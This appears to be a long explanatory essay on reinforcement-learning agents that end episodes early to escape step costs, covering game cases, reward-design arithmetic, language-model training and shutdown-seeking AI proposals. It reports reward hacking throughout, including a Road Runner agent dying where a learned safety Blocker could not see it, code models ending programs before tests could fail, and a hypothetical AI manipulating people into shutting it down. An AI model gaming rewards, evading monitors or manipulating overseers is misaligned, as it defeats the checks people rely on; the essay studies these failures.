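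The post is a short first-hand account with no code, no measurements and no information on whether changing the rewards fixed the problem. Better-documented reports of agents ending episodes early under negative rewards appear in the imitation-learning work of Kostrikov and colleagues and of Konstantinidis and colleagues.

### Dying to get back to the corner

In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy presented PlayFun, a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System. It isn't a reinforcement-learning agent, because it isn't trained with a reward. A companion program examines a recording of a person playing and finds values in the console's memory that tend to go up, such as the score or the character's position. PlayFun then tries many sequences of button presses, looks at where each might lead over the next few seconds, and plays the one that raises those values most.

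In *Bubble Bobble*, PlayFun began by wasting the lives of the dinosaur it controlled. The dinosaur reappears in its starting corner after a death, and Murphy's explanation is that the program treated dying as a fast way to get there. The program's objective included no penalty for dying.

PlayFun's behavior on its last life supports Murphy's explanation. Another death would then have ended the game instead of returning the dinosaur to the corner, and PlayFun started to play carefully. It even paused the game when the position looked bad and waited until it found a promising sequence of moves. This is close to the experiment of changing what a death does, although Murphy didn't set it up as one and it happened in a single run.

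Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* notes that Murphy presented the work at SIGBOVIK, a conference held every 1 April that features a lot of spoof research. Murphy states that his research is real, and he published videos of the program playing, so the behavior is fairly well attested. His explanation of why the program behaved this way is an interpretation, but a plausible one.

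### Road Runner and the easier level

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learned to die at a precise moment in the Atari game *Road Runner*. The player runs from the Coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. Staying alive on Level 1 is easy, but dying there made the agent repeat part of the level. It scored more by replaying Level 1 than by moving on to Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

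This case involved no step cost. The agent gained from dying because it was still bad at Level 2. Saunders and colleagues remark that a human player would never get stuck like this. The beginner on the loading dock has a similar problem. In both cases, carrying on is worth little only because the agent hasn't learned to do the task well.

The case also appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a crowdsourced list maintained by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna. The paper cited in the entry describes an agent going back for more points, but according to the entry, the agent kills itself at the end of Level 1 to avoid losing in Level 2. A reader who knew only the list might therefore count the death as termination-seeking.

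Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would kill it on Level 1. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over from them. The agent received a penalty whenever the Blocker stopped it.

This worked until the agent had played for 16 million frames, when it found another way to die. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker did not classify this as dangerous, presumably because that part of the screen looked different from the examples in its training data, so the agent could die without a penalty. The death rate rose to about one every 500 frames, compared with one every 200 for an agent with no human oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in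 the Blocker's training data and retrained it, which reduced the rate to one every 10,000 frames.

The death rate had also spiked briefly earlier in training, but the agent's reward fell during those spikes, so Saunders and colleagues don't count them as the same trick. Without a record of the reward, those earlier deaths would have looked the same as the ones that raised it.

Saunders and colleagues describe the trick as one that agents were already known to discover, and cite *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016). That paper supports this claim only in part. Its table of Atari games, sorted by how hard they are to explore, lists *Road Runner* as one of eight in which simple random exploration finds a "score exploit", a way to maximize the score without doing what the game asks. The table and the text around it don't describe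 the exploits, so the account of the deaths comes from Saunders and colleagues.

### Trading a life for a life in Q*bert

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained a neural network to play it with an evolution strategy. In each round, 798 randomly altered copies of the network played one episode each, and the program combined the best 50 into the next version. The only training signal was the total game score, with no discounting and no penalty for time.

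One of the resulting agents collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died too, which earned enough points for an extra life. The agent kept repeating this.

The agent loses almost nothing by dying, since it gets the life back and keeps the points. The trick also depends on Chrabaszcz and colleagues letting each episode run through all of the agent's lives, which they did so that it could learn strategies that span several of them. If the episode had ended at the first death, the agent could have done this at most once.

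Many Atari experiments treat every life as a separate episode. That would remove the incentive to die in both *Q\*bert* and *Road Runner*, but it can lower scores in other games. In the standard version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has some randomness in the controls, Bellemare and colleagues found that their agent averaged about 1,127 points when episodes continued after a death and about 143 when they didn't. They call the finding anecdotal and report no difference in a version without the randomness. It is still a reason not to end the episode at every death just to stop one exploit.

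The *Q\*bert* case is the best documented of the game reports. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe it themselves and published a video and their code, but they don't say how many of their training runs ended this way. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the agent as repeating the cycle forever, but the episodes stopped after 25,000 steps.

### Deaths that only look deliberate

An agent can also die regularly without gaining anything from it. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, most of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained dived to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. The researchers' explanation is that the agents couldn't detect the lack of oxygen, though they might look suicidal on video. This behavior scored far better than random play, and the training algorithm, an evolution strategy, had difficulty improving on it.

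PlayFun is a closer comparison with the student project, because it also played *Pac-Man* and also ran into ghosts. It avoided them well for most of the level, then drifted so far from the last pellets that none of the sequences it was considering would reach one. It had nothing left to gain in any direction, so it ran into the ghosts and died with 13 pellets uneaten. Its objective had no time penalty, so a step cost can't have been the reason.

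For comparison with the Blocker, Saunders and colleagues trained a *Road Runner* agent that was heavily penalized for dying on Level 1 but not prevented from doing so. They set the penalty 15,000 points above the best score that unsupervised agents had reached, so that no reward after a death could make up for it. By the reasoning behind the penalty thresholds, this should have been enough. The agent died less often than an unsupervised one, but its death rate did not seem to be falling toward zero. At random times it also got stuck in a policy that killed it quickly, incurring the penalty repeatedly.

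The likely cause is forgetting. Once an agent has learned to avoid a mistake, its recent experience contains few examples of it, so further training can overwrite what the agent learned. Saunders and colleagues tested this in *Pong*, where they had forbidden the agent from entering the bottom of the screen. They counted how often a trained agent tried to enter it, with learning on or off and with or without randomness in its choice of actions.

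| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts increased when randomness was removed from the agent's choices while learning was on, and decreased only when learning was switched off. This suggests that random choices did not cause them. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3.

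They didn't repeat this test in *Road Runner*, so forgetting is only the probable explanation there. But the result matters for every report that relies on a description of an agent's behavior, because an agent that repeatedly heads for its death may have a reward that favors dying, or it may have forgotten that dying reduces its total reward.

### Ending the game to avoid losing it

Some agents stop a game because its normal ending would go badly for them. One entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes a 2008 paper by Salge and others, who evolved computer players for a strategy game. Players that lost were more likely to be removed from the population, and several developed ways to crash the game. Crashing let them avoid the penalty for losing, and seems to have carried no penalty of its own. The quotation doesn't mention a cost per turn.

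PlayFun stacked the falling blocks very badly in *Tetris*. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. This is the reverse of termination-seeking, because the program put off the ending indefinitely. It could do so because waiting carried no penalty. If each paused second had carried one, the program would at some point have done better by losing.

### Language models that stop working early

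None of these cases involves a language model, and evidence from games is weak support for any claim about how often such a model quits. But the same arithmetic applies to language models. A developer who trains one to do research or write software may penalize it for every turn, tool call or word, because each takes time and money. The model can end the episode at any time by giving an answer.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. The model is right 30% of the time if it answers at once, and 95% of the time if it first makes 40 tool calls at 0.02 points each. The average returns are:

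- answering at once: 0.30
- doing the work: 0.95 − 40 × 0.02 = 0.15

Guessing scores better, even though the penalty for each tool call is small and doing the work would more than triple the chance of a correct answer. The developer could fix this by lowering the penalty to below about 0.016 points per call, or by subtracting more than about 0.23 points for a wrong answer. As on the loading dock, neither figure is safe for longer tasks. A task that needs 60 calls would lose 1.2 points in penalties, more than a correct answer can earn, so guessing would score higher even with 0.23 points subtracted for a wrong answer. Subtracting more than about 0.43 points would make the average score from guessing negative, but a model that can decline to answer and score zero would then do best to give up immediately.

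Early stopping is harder to diagnose in a language model than in Pac-Man. The developer added the penalty to reduce tool calls, so a drop may just mean that the model has become more efficient. Giving up can also be the right decision, as it was for the concert-goer who didn't hire a jet. A convincing report would have to show that the model stopped on tasks it could have finished, that stopping made more of its answers wrong, and that it resumed working when the developer removed the penalty.

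### Counting the cases

One copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Three describe an agent that dies on purpose, in *Bubble Bobble*, *Road Runner* and *Q\*bert*, and a fourth describes the players that crashed their strategy game. No entry describes an agent that ended its episode to stop a running cost.

The list doesn't show that this behavior is rare, because it includes only cases that people noticed, found striking and sent in. Nobody finds it remarkable when a robot falls over early in training. Developers may also fix the problem before they publish, as Knox and colleagues suspect the teams behind the driving rewards did. In that case, the paper describes only the reward that worked.

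The published cases can't show how often agents die, crash or quit on purpose, because the reports leave out the number of training runs in which the agent could have done the same thing and didn't. They do show that ordinary training and search methods find deaths that increase the agent's total reward, sometimes within hours and sometimes after millions of frames, even when someone is trying to prevent it.

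Showing that a step cost caused the behavior requires a comparison, which would be easy to run in a small project. The SparkDev team could have trained the same Pac-Man agent again with the time penalty set to zero. If it had still run at the ghosts, that would have ruled out the penalty as the cause.

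## Endings that escape the penalty

A catastrophe penalty covers only events that a designer lists and a program detects, but an agent can end its episode any way the environment allows.

Suppose the dock robot's fall detector is faulty, so that a fall incurs the penalty only with probability q. Falling is then worth −2 − qP on average. Delivering the box is still worth −50, so it scores higher only if

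P > 48 / q.

If the detector catches every fall, the penalty must exceed 48, as before. If it catches a tenth of them, the penalty must exceed 480, and if it catches a hundredth, 4,800. At q = 0 no penalty is large enough, because the robot never receives it.

A robot also learns slowly from a rare penalty. At q = 0.1, a robot that has fallen ten times has about a 35% chance of never having received the penalty, in which case its experience is that falling loses 2 points.

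The agent's own choices can change q as well. Suppose a designer pushes the robot off the dock at random points, finds that the detector catches half the falls, and sets P at 100. If all the misses happen along one side of the dock, the robot can go there and fall without a penalty. The *Road Runner* agent that Saunders and colleagues trained exploited a similar gap by learning to die in a part of the screen where the Blocker didn't detect the danger.

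### Exits that nobody listed

Suppose the dock has a ramp, 30 steps away, that leads off the simulated map. The program ends the episode there because it has nothing more to simulate, and the designer did not think to penalize leaving. Leaving by the ramp is worth −30. With P at 20, the robot still chooses the ledge, which is worth −22. With P at 100, the ledge is worth −102, so the robot takes the ramp. The robot switches to the ramp once P exceeds 28, and no value of P makes delivery the best choice.

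Raising P would make the falls disappear, so a designer might not realize that the penalty hadn't worked without also counting deliveries. An unpenalized exit is harmless only if it is far enough away, which on this dock means more than 50 steps.

A smaller penalty for one kind of failure has a similar effect. The blocked car on the roundabout, for example, scores better by leaving its lane than by colliding.

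Faults in the simulator can also let an agent end a run early. If the physics calculation produces an impossible value, such as an infinite speed, the program may reset and start a new run. The agent doesn't have to understand the fault to exploit it. If runs that trigger the reset score higher than the others, training will make the actions that led to it more common. *Specification Gaming Examples* reports a case in which players crashed their strategy game to avoid losing.

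A crash that is recorded as a delivery can be worse than one that merely goes unpenalized, because it earns the delivery reward. Suppose the program detects a delivery by checking only the box's horizontal position, and part of the delivery area extends past the ledge. A fall there counts as a delivery. If that spot is 2 steps away, the robot scores −2 + 10 = 8 for falling and −50 for driving to the proper place.

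### The cut-off in a supply-chain task

Reading a task's rules can reveal this kind of gap before anyone trains an agent. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, studied how well language models estimate the budget a task will need. One of their tasks puts a model in charge of an electronics supplier for 11 steps of two weeks each. The firm starts with $500,000 in cash and no stock. Its reward at each step is

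operating profit − charges for unfilled orders and overfull retail warehouses − 50,000 if cash is below zero.

If cash drops below −$200,000, the episode ends immediately. Lin and colleagues chose this two-stage rule so that one small misjudgment early on wouldn't end the run. The formula has no separate penalty for crossing this limit. The step that crosses it leaves the firm with negative cash, so it presumably incurs the usual penalty of 50,000, and no penalties follow.

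The charge is meant to discourage insolvency, but it acts as a step cost for a firm that is already insolvent. Suppose a firm's cash goes negative at step 4 and stays between zero and the limit until step 11. The firm incurs the charge eight times, totaling 400,000. If its cash falls past the limit at step 4 instead, it incurs the charge once. Ending early saves 350,000 but gives up seven steps of profit, so it scores higher if the firm expects to make less than 50,000 a step after its other charges.

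A well-stocked firm should make more than that, because its normal sales are about $116,000 a week and manufacturing costs reduce cash but don't count against the reward. An insolvent firm with nothing to sell, however, loses 50,000 at each step for negative cash and 16,000 for fixed running costs, plus the charges for unfilled orders. Over seven more steps it would lose at least 462,000, so carrying on would be the better choice only if the penalty for the cut-off were larger than that.

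The firm might be able to reach the limit with little loss of reward, since paying for a large order drains its cash without lowering its reward. That depends on whether the program accepts orders the firm can't afford.

All of this follows from the published rules, not from observed model behavior, and the code may contain a charge that the formula leaves out. Lin and colleagues trained models to estimate budgets, not to run the firm, so no model could have discovered the gap through training. The five models that did run the firm averaged 12.00 turns, the full length according to the main text (the appendix says 11), so it seems that none of them crossed the limit.

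### Penalties that fall due after the time limit

Although an agent usually can't make a time limit come sooner, it can start a disaster so late that the penalty would come only after the limit.

The drone loses 1 point for each step it runs its motors. Suppose it has 50 steps left and is high enough that a fall would take 60. It loses 50 points if it hovers until the end. If it cuts the motors, it loses none, because the run stops while it is still in the air. If the learning program records the time limit as a true ending, the size of the crash penalty makes no difference.

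*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* includes a small task with this structure. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap for 1 point and then lose 1 point at every later step. If it can observe how much time is left, its best plan is to jump on the last step, because the episode ends before it loses any points.

Something similar happened with Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of 300 steps. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained some distance and would have led to a fall if the run had continued, but the episode ended before the fall could reduce the agent's reward. Hopper earns points for moving forward and staying upright, so the agent wasn't escaping step costs.

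Another task in the paper shows how a crash matters less as the step limit approaches. A car is stuck in a queue and earns 1 point if it reaches an exit. Waiting moves it forward one place half the time. Overtaking works 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it causes a collision, which ends the episode with no penalty beyond the lost chance of arriving. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because 80% is better than 50%. With two steps left, it should wait, because waiting first gives it a 90% chance of arriving and overtaking first gives it 88%, assuming the other 10% of overtaking attempts leave the car where it was.

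That behavior is sensible if the task really ends at the limit. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the program should record a truncation and estimate the later rewards. With this correction, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* trained a Hopper agent on 200-step episodes, and the agent learned to hop for at least a million steps. The correction also made learning much faster in a grid task with a cost of 1 point per step and a 200-step limit. No agent in these experiments was reported to use the time limit to escape step costs, so the results are evidence that recording the limit as a real ending damages learning, but not that it causes termination-seeking.

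The correction is accurate only if the estimate is. If every fall in the drone's training has continued past the limit, the program has never recorded a crash, so its estimate for a falling drone won't include the penalty.

### Claiming to have finished, or giving up

Some agents can end an episode by reporting that the task is done. Suppose the dock robot can send a "delivered" signal from anywhere, which takes one step. The program then pays the 10 points unless a check shows that the report is false, in which case it charges P. If the check catches false reports with probability q, a false report is worth

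−1 + (1 − q) × 10 − qP,

so an honest delivery scores higher only if P is above 59/q − 10. At q = 0.1 that means a penalty above 580, compared with 480 for a fall that the detector catches equally rarely. The threshold is higher mainly because a false report usually earns the delivery reward as well.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that some code-writing models had learned to end a program before its tests could fail, so that the run counted as a success.

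Reporting that a task is impossible can also be an easy way to avoid the step penalty, if a wrong report isn't penalized. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model to either estimate the remaining budget for a partly finished puzzle or answer "impossible". A correct "impossible" earned 0.2 points, a correct estimate earned up to 1.8 depending on its precision, and a wrong answer earned zero.

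The model trained by reinforcement learning alone ended up answering "impossible" every time. Half of the test puzzles were impossible, so this scored 0.1 points on average, compared with about 0.02 for the untrained model. A model first trained on examples of correct answers reached 0.29, so giving up was far from the best policy, but it was better than anything the untrained model could do. The dock robot that can't find its goal is in much the same position, although the puzzles had no step penalty because each took only one answer.

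The larger models in *BAGEN*, which had no such training, tended to continue for too long, so language models don't generally give up too soon. After using 60% of the budget on runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time.

### Runs that training throws away

Trainers sometimes discard a run, and then no penalty in it can affect the policy. This is common when language models learn to reason. The trainer sets a maximum length and cuts off any answer that reaches it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for language models, warns that penalizing these answers can punish sound reasoning just for being long. One of the alternatives it tests is to leave the cut-off answers out of the training update.

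An answer left out of the update gets no score, rather than a score of zero. Common algorithms compare several answers to the same question, then make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. A discarded answer is made neither more nor less likely, so it avoids the penalty a wrong answer gets.

A simple example with only three outcomes (right, wrong and over-long) shows how this can lead to longer answers. Each update lowers the model's preference for wrong answers and raises its preference for right ones by the same amount. If wrong answers are more common, this frees more probability than the right answers take up, and the rest goes to over-long answers. The model will therefore run past the limit more often on questions it usually gets wrong, even though nothing rewards it for doing so.

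Several training reports fit this pattern. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40% of a model's answers initially ran past a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Under one method of discarding these over-long answers, their share rose during training. Accuracy on the finished answers kept improving, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

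*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that coding models' answers grew faster and settled closer to the length limit as the trainer discarded more of the cut-off ones. Discarding 30% had almost as much effect on growth as discarding all of them. The best final performance came from a rule that kept cut-off answers in training if they were wrong or repetitive, so those could still count against the model. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), keeping cut-off answers also helped in the last stage of training, which had a limit of 32,000 tokens, raising all four reported scores by 1.2 to 2.9 points.

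These results don't prove that the models were escaping a penalty. Once length is no longer penalized, a model may write more because longer reasoning can produce better answers.

*DAPO* also proposes a penalty that rises gradually as an answer nears the limit. With a limit of 10,000 tokens and a penalty that starts at 8,000, an answer of 9,000 tokens loses half a point and one beyond the limit loses a full point. Over-long answers no longer escape the penalty, but each of the last 2,000 tokens before the limit now has a step cost, so a model that is unlikely to reach a correct answer may do better to stop at 8,000 tokens and guess.

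Discarding can also fail for reasons unrelated to incentives. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which so many good answers reached the limit that discarding them removed most of the training data. Too few answers remained to compare, and learning stalled. The remedy was to raise the limit.

### Interruption by a person

A person who takes over from a badly behaved agent also ends its episode. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this with a passenger in a self-driving car. Each thing the passenger dislikes adds to a hidden total, C, which the car can't observe. At every step, the chance that the passenger ends the ride is

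1 / (1 + e^(b − C)),

where b is the passenger's tolerance. After an interruption, the car receives zero reward for the rest of the episode.

With b = 4 and no annoyances, the chance of interruption is about 1.8% per step, so an interruption takes about 56 steps on average. Once C reaches 4, the chance is 50% and the average falls to 2 steps. A car that earns half a point per step can therefore expect about 28 points while its passenger is content, but only 1 more once C is at 4. This gives the car an incentive not to annoy the passenger, even with no penalty for being interrupted.

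Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game where the car earns points for overtaking. Five people marked the moments in recorded drives when continual discomfort would have led them to stop the car, and a model trained on 512 of these interruptions then simulated the passenger. A standard agent that ignored the interruptions averaged 4.9 points, and one with a fixed penalty for each interruption averaged 7.4. An agent that estimated the passenger's hidden total averaged 8.3 without any penalty. Scores varied too much across the five training runs to separate the last two agents, but both did clearly better than the first.

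Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding interruption and maximizing reward are aligned goals, because an agent that lasts longer collects more reward. This holds because every reward in their model is between 0 and 1. If the car instead lost 1 point per step, it could expect to lose about 56 points with a contented passenger and 2 with an annoyed one. It would then do best to annoy the passenger quickly, and an accurate estimate of what the passenger dislikes would help it do so. Tennenholtz and colleagues didn't test negative rewards.

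### AI that aims at its own shutdown

The incentive to be interrupted could also serve as a safety measure. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and then making that goal hard to reach. In one of their examples, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and people offer access to it in exchange for useful work. If the AI learns to hack, it will open the safe and turn itself off instead of using the skill against anyone. The designers also learn from the shutdown that the AI has acquired a dangerous ability.

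They also see an advantage in making shutdown the goal. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it has a reason to keep checking and gathering resources, which an AI that has shut down can't do. To train an AI to seek shutdown, they suggest a large reward for pressing a shutdown button. But the AI might come to value pressing the button more than shutting down, and disable the shutdown so that it can keep pressing. They mention the negative rewards studied by Martin and colleagues as a possible way around this.

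The main objection is that an AI could get itself switched off by misbehaving, since people switch off machines that misbehave. In earlier work, Soares and others worried that a shutdown-seeking AI would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this version of the objection and acknowledge that the AI might also annoy or frighten people into pressing it. In a footnote, they add that an AI with access to a bomb might decide to destroy itself along with much of the population.

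Designing an agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button is hard. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. The dock example gives a rough idea of the difficulty. The robot is indifferent between delivering the box and taking an unpenalized exit only if the exit is exactly 50 steps away. It leaves if the exit is even one step nearer and delivers the box if the exit is even one step farther.

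Goldstein and Robinson reply that manipulation signals a badly designed environment, not a flaw in the goal. If the AI misbehaves, people shut it down, change the environment and try again. For example, people could respond to misbehavior with a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power until it is almost off and can't do anything to speed up the process. Doing the assigned work would then be the better route to its goal. They argue that a critic could defeat the proposal only by showing that no environment could make it work.

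Like the penalty on the dock, a slow shutdown is in effect a penalty on one kind of ending, so it deters only the misbehavior that people detect. People also have to keep the shutdown slow when the AI is doing serious damage, which is when they have most reason to turn it off completely. If cutting the AI's computing power stops the damage just as fast, they can wait, but that won't stop harm that continues without the AI, such as harm from a program it has already released.

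The plan to try again also assumes that people can recover from the first failure. They can in Goldstein and Robinson's example, an image generator that produces disturbing pictures until somebody switches it off, but they might not be able to if the AI has a bomb.

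## Reward designs that remove the incentive to end early

A designer who can't list every ending, or can't work out how large a penalty has to be, can change the rewards so that the agent gains nothing by ending early. When an episode fails, some designs deduct the step penalties the agent avoided. Others make the penalty for ordinary steps small enough that avoiding it gives the agent no reason to end the episode.

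### Charging for the rest of the episode

*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (Bakker, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent to run fewer compute-heavy simulations while improving a design, such as the position of an antenna. At each step, the agent can call the full simulator or use a fast approximation, a small neural network trained on the results of earlier calls. The agent loses 1 point for each simulator call and none for using the approximation. An episode succeeds when the design reaches a target quality. It fails if the agent uses up its budget of L calls or reaches 1,000 steps.

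With that cost alone, an agent could get the best possible score, zero, by never calling the simulator and letting the episode fail. Bakker and colleagues therefore charge a failed episode for the calls it didn't make, plus 1 point. After l calls, the charge is

(L − l) + 1.

Suppose the budget is 20 and the episode fails after 6 calls. The agent has lost 6 points for those calls and loses another 15, one for each of the 14 unused calls plus 1 more, for a total of −21. Failing after no calls, or after all 20, also gives −21. The worst success uses all 20 calls and scores −20, so every success scores higher than every failure.

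Under a fixed penalty of any size, an undiscounted agent that can't avoid failing has a reason to fail quickly. This charge removes that reason, because each extra step before the failure lowers the charge by 1. It also covers endings that the designer didn't think of, since the program applies it whenever an episode ends without reaching the target. An ending that the program wrongly records as a success would still not be charged. On the loading dock, with a limit of 200 steps, a robot that falls after 2 steps would lose 2 points for the steps and 199 for the charge, for a total of −201, compared with −50 for delivering the box.

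The drawback is that an agent that is going to fail has no incentive to make fewer calls, because a failure scores −21 whether it makes 20 useless calls or none. An agent that always fails early in training therefore gets no guidance from the reward until it first succeeds.

The rule also doesn't make the agent as reliable as possible. Suppose that, with the same budget of 20, one policy makes 2 calls and succeeds 80% of the time, while another makes 15 calls and always succeeds. Their average returns are:

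- 2 calls: 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−21) = −5.8
- 15 calls: −15

The agent does better with the unreliable policy. To reverse this, the designer would have to increase the penalty for unused calls by more than 47 points instead of 1.

Discounting can undo the remedy. Bakker and colleagues use γ = 1, but with γ = 0.99, a charge that arrives after 1,000 steps keeps about 0.004% of its weight. Even with their usual budget of 50 calls, an agent that never called the simulator would then lose only about 0.002 points.

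Bakker and colleagues' trained agents needed up to ten times fewer simulator calls than the methods they were compared with. When placing an antenna in an office, two versions of the agent averaged 7 and 8 calls, while the strongest alternative averaged 23. These comparisons are between whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the charge. However, Bakker and colleagues report that training was more stable when they based the charge on unused calls instead of unused steps.

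### Estimating the remaining cost

A call budget puts a ceiling on what an agent can still spend. Without one, the designer has to estimate the remaining cost. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for simulated pedestrians, who should reach a goal using as little energy as possible. In their basic model, a typical pedestrian moving at v metres per second uses

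2.23 + 1.26v²

joules per second for each kilogram of body weight. The energy used per metre is lowest at about 1.33 metres per second, where it is 3.35 joules.

Each simulated pedestrian's episode lasts at most 20 seconds. Standing still for that long uses 44.6 joules, less than walking to a goal more than about 13 metres away, so a pedestrian with a more distant goal scores better by waiting for the time limit than by walking. Extending the limit to more than twice the walking time would fix this, but longer episodes slow training, and the time needed to walk through a crowd is hard to predict.

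Kwiatkowski and colleagues instead penalize pedestrians who haven't arrived by the time limit, based on the distance they have left. In one version the penalty is 3.35 joules per metre, the energy needed to walk straight to the goal at the most efficient speed. Getting through a crowd takes more energy than that, so a pedestrian may get a higher reward by walking up to the crowd and stopping.

The other version bases the penalty on the pedestrian's average speed towards the goal so far. Slower pedestrians get larger penalties, but dividing by speed can produce absurd values. By the energy formula, the last 10 metres take about 34 joules at 1.33 metres per second, 224 at 0.1 and 2,230 at 0.01. At zero speed the penalty is infinite. A pedestrian who has moved away from the goal has a negative average speed, which would turn the penalty into a reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore treat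 any average below 0.1 metres per second as 0.1, which caps the penalty for each remaining metre.

They tested both versions of the penalty on agents that had already learned to walk to their goals, after switching them to a reward based on energy use with γ = 0.99. Without a penalty for not arriving, the agents soon stood still for the whole episode. With the average-speed penalty, they kept some of their ability but reached their goals much less often than before. With the best-speed penalty, they crept towards the goal, taking advantage of the lenient penalty at the end. Agents trained on energy use with γ = 1 kept walking as well as before, even without a penalty. This suggests that discounting caused much of the problem. At γ = 0.99, a penalty at the end of a 200-step episode is discounted to only about 13% of its value at the start.

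### Scoring blackouts in a power-network competition

In the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, which the French grid operator RTE helps to run, entrants write programs to keep a simulated electricity grid working. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes a scoring rule with three costs: the electricity lost in the lines, the program's interventions, and any blackout. The blackout cost is the electricity still to be supplied in the scenario, multiplied by the current price.

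Suppose a week's electricity is worth 100 and running the grid for the week costs 4. A program that lets the grid fail halfway through is charged 2 for running it and 50 for the blackout, a total of 52 instead of the 4 it would be charged for running the grid all week. Ending early leaves the program worse off at any point in the week, as long as running the grid costs less than the electricity it carries is worth.

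A program that fails late in a scenario can still score better than one that completes it, although the paper states that completing it always scores better. This is because the blackout cost shrinks as the scenario nears its end. In a week of five-minute steps, a blackout at the last step costs only about 0.05. A program that had run the grid at a cost of 3 until then would total 3.05, which is better than a more careful program's total of 4 for the full week. The rule in *Simulating, Fast and Slow* avoids this by giving every failure the same total.

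The competition also used its score to rank programs, not to train them. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* that entrants to the 2020 edition could design their own training rewards. On that edition's scale, an immediate blackout scored −100, a program that did nothing scored 0, and completing a scenario scored 80. Only the last 20 points depended on running the grid more cheaply, so cost savings counted for much less than survival. The winning team averaged 59.26 on one track and 51.06 on the other, so it can't have completed every scenario.

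Part of the scoring software shows why the blackout cost matters. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2RPNSandBoxScore* calculates only the running cost of each step, and returns a cost of 1 if there is an error. According to its comments, it should not be used as a training reward because it is an unscaled cost to be minimized. Reversing the sign wouldn't make it safe, because every step would then have a negative reward and an agent could stop the losses by causing a blackout.

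The first edition instead scored each step by the spare capacity on the lines, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). An illegal action scored zero for that step, which is a punishment only if ordinary steps score above zero.

### Survival bonuses and rewards for progress

If no step has a negative reward and ending the episode is worth zero, an agent can't gain by ending early. Designers often keep step rewards from going negative by adding a survival bonus, such as the reward for staying upright in Hopper.

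In a task with a goal, the bonus also has to stay below the step cost, or the agent will stall. On the dock, with a penalty of 20 and no discounting, the bonus has to be between 0.48 and 1. If the route were 600 steps long, it would have to be between 0.95 and 1, which would cancel almost all of the step cost and leave the robot little incentive to finish quickly.

A reward for progress avoids this conflict, because an agent can't collect it by waiting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues pay their pedestrians about 3.35 points for each metre they get closer to the goal. Combined with the energy cost, the reward per second for walking straight towards the goal is

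3.35v − 2.23 − 1.26v² ≈ −1.26 × (v − 1.33)².

At the best speed the reward is zero, so a pedestrian with a clear path has no penalty to escape by ending the episode early. Standing still loses 2.23 points per second. Walking in circles doesn't help either, because the pedestrian loses points for each metre it moves away from the goal. Discounting doesn't change a reward of zero, so the best speed doesn't depend on γ. Kwiatkowski and colleagues derive this result by differentiating the return.

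They trained agents with and without this progress reward in five crowd scenarios, eight times each. The figures below are the average energy used, including the penalty for not arriving, so lower is better.

| Scenario | Energy cost only | Energy cost and progress reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a circle | 460 | 67 |
| Crossing corridors | 454 | 81 |
| Walking along a corridor | 451 | 103 |
| Waiting for a moving obstacle | 463 | 108 |
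| Passing through a narrow gap | 460 | 106 |

The agents without the progress reward learned to stand still. The two sets of agents differed only in that reward, so this is strong evidence that the reward works, at least for simulated walkers. The best training scheme already had a progress reward, and adding the average-speed penalty for not arriving helped it in some scenarios and hurt it in others.

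The progress reward offsets the energy cost only on a direct route. A pedestrian who has to wait or walk around a crowd still loses points, and straight-line distance is a poor measure of progress if a wall is in the way. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest using distance along the shortest available path instead.

The paper also describes a reward from earlier work that can make agents take needlessly long routes. It gives points for progress and deducts them for any departure from the preferred speed, whatever direction the agent is walking in. An agent that meets a crowd loses points by slowing down but not by walking a detour at full speed, so it may take the detour instead.

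### Clipping negative rewards

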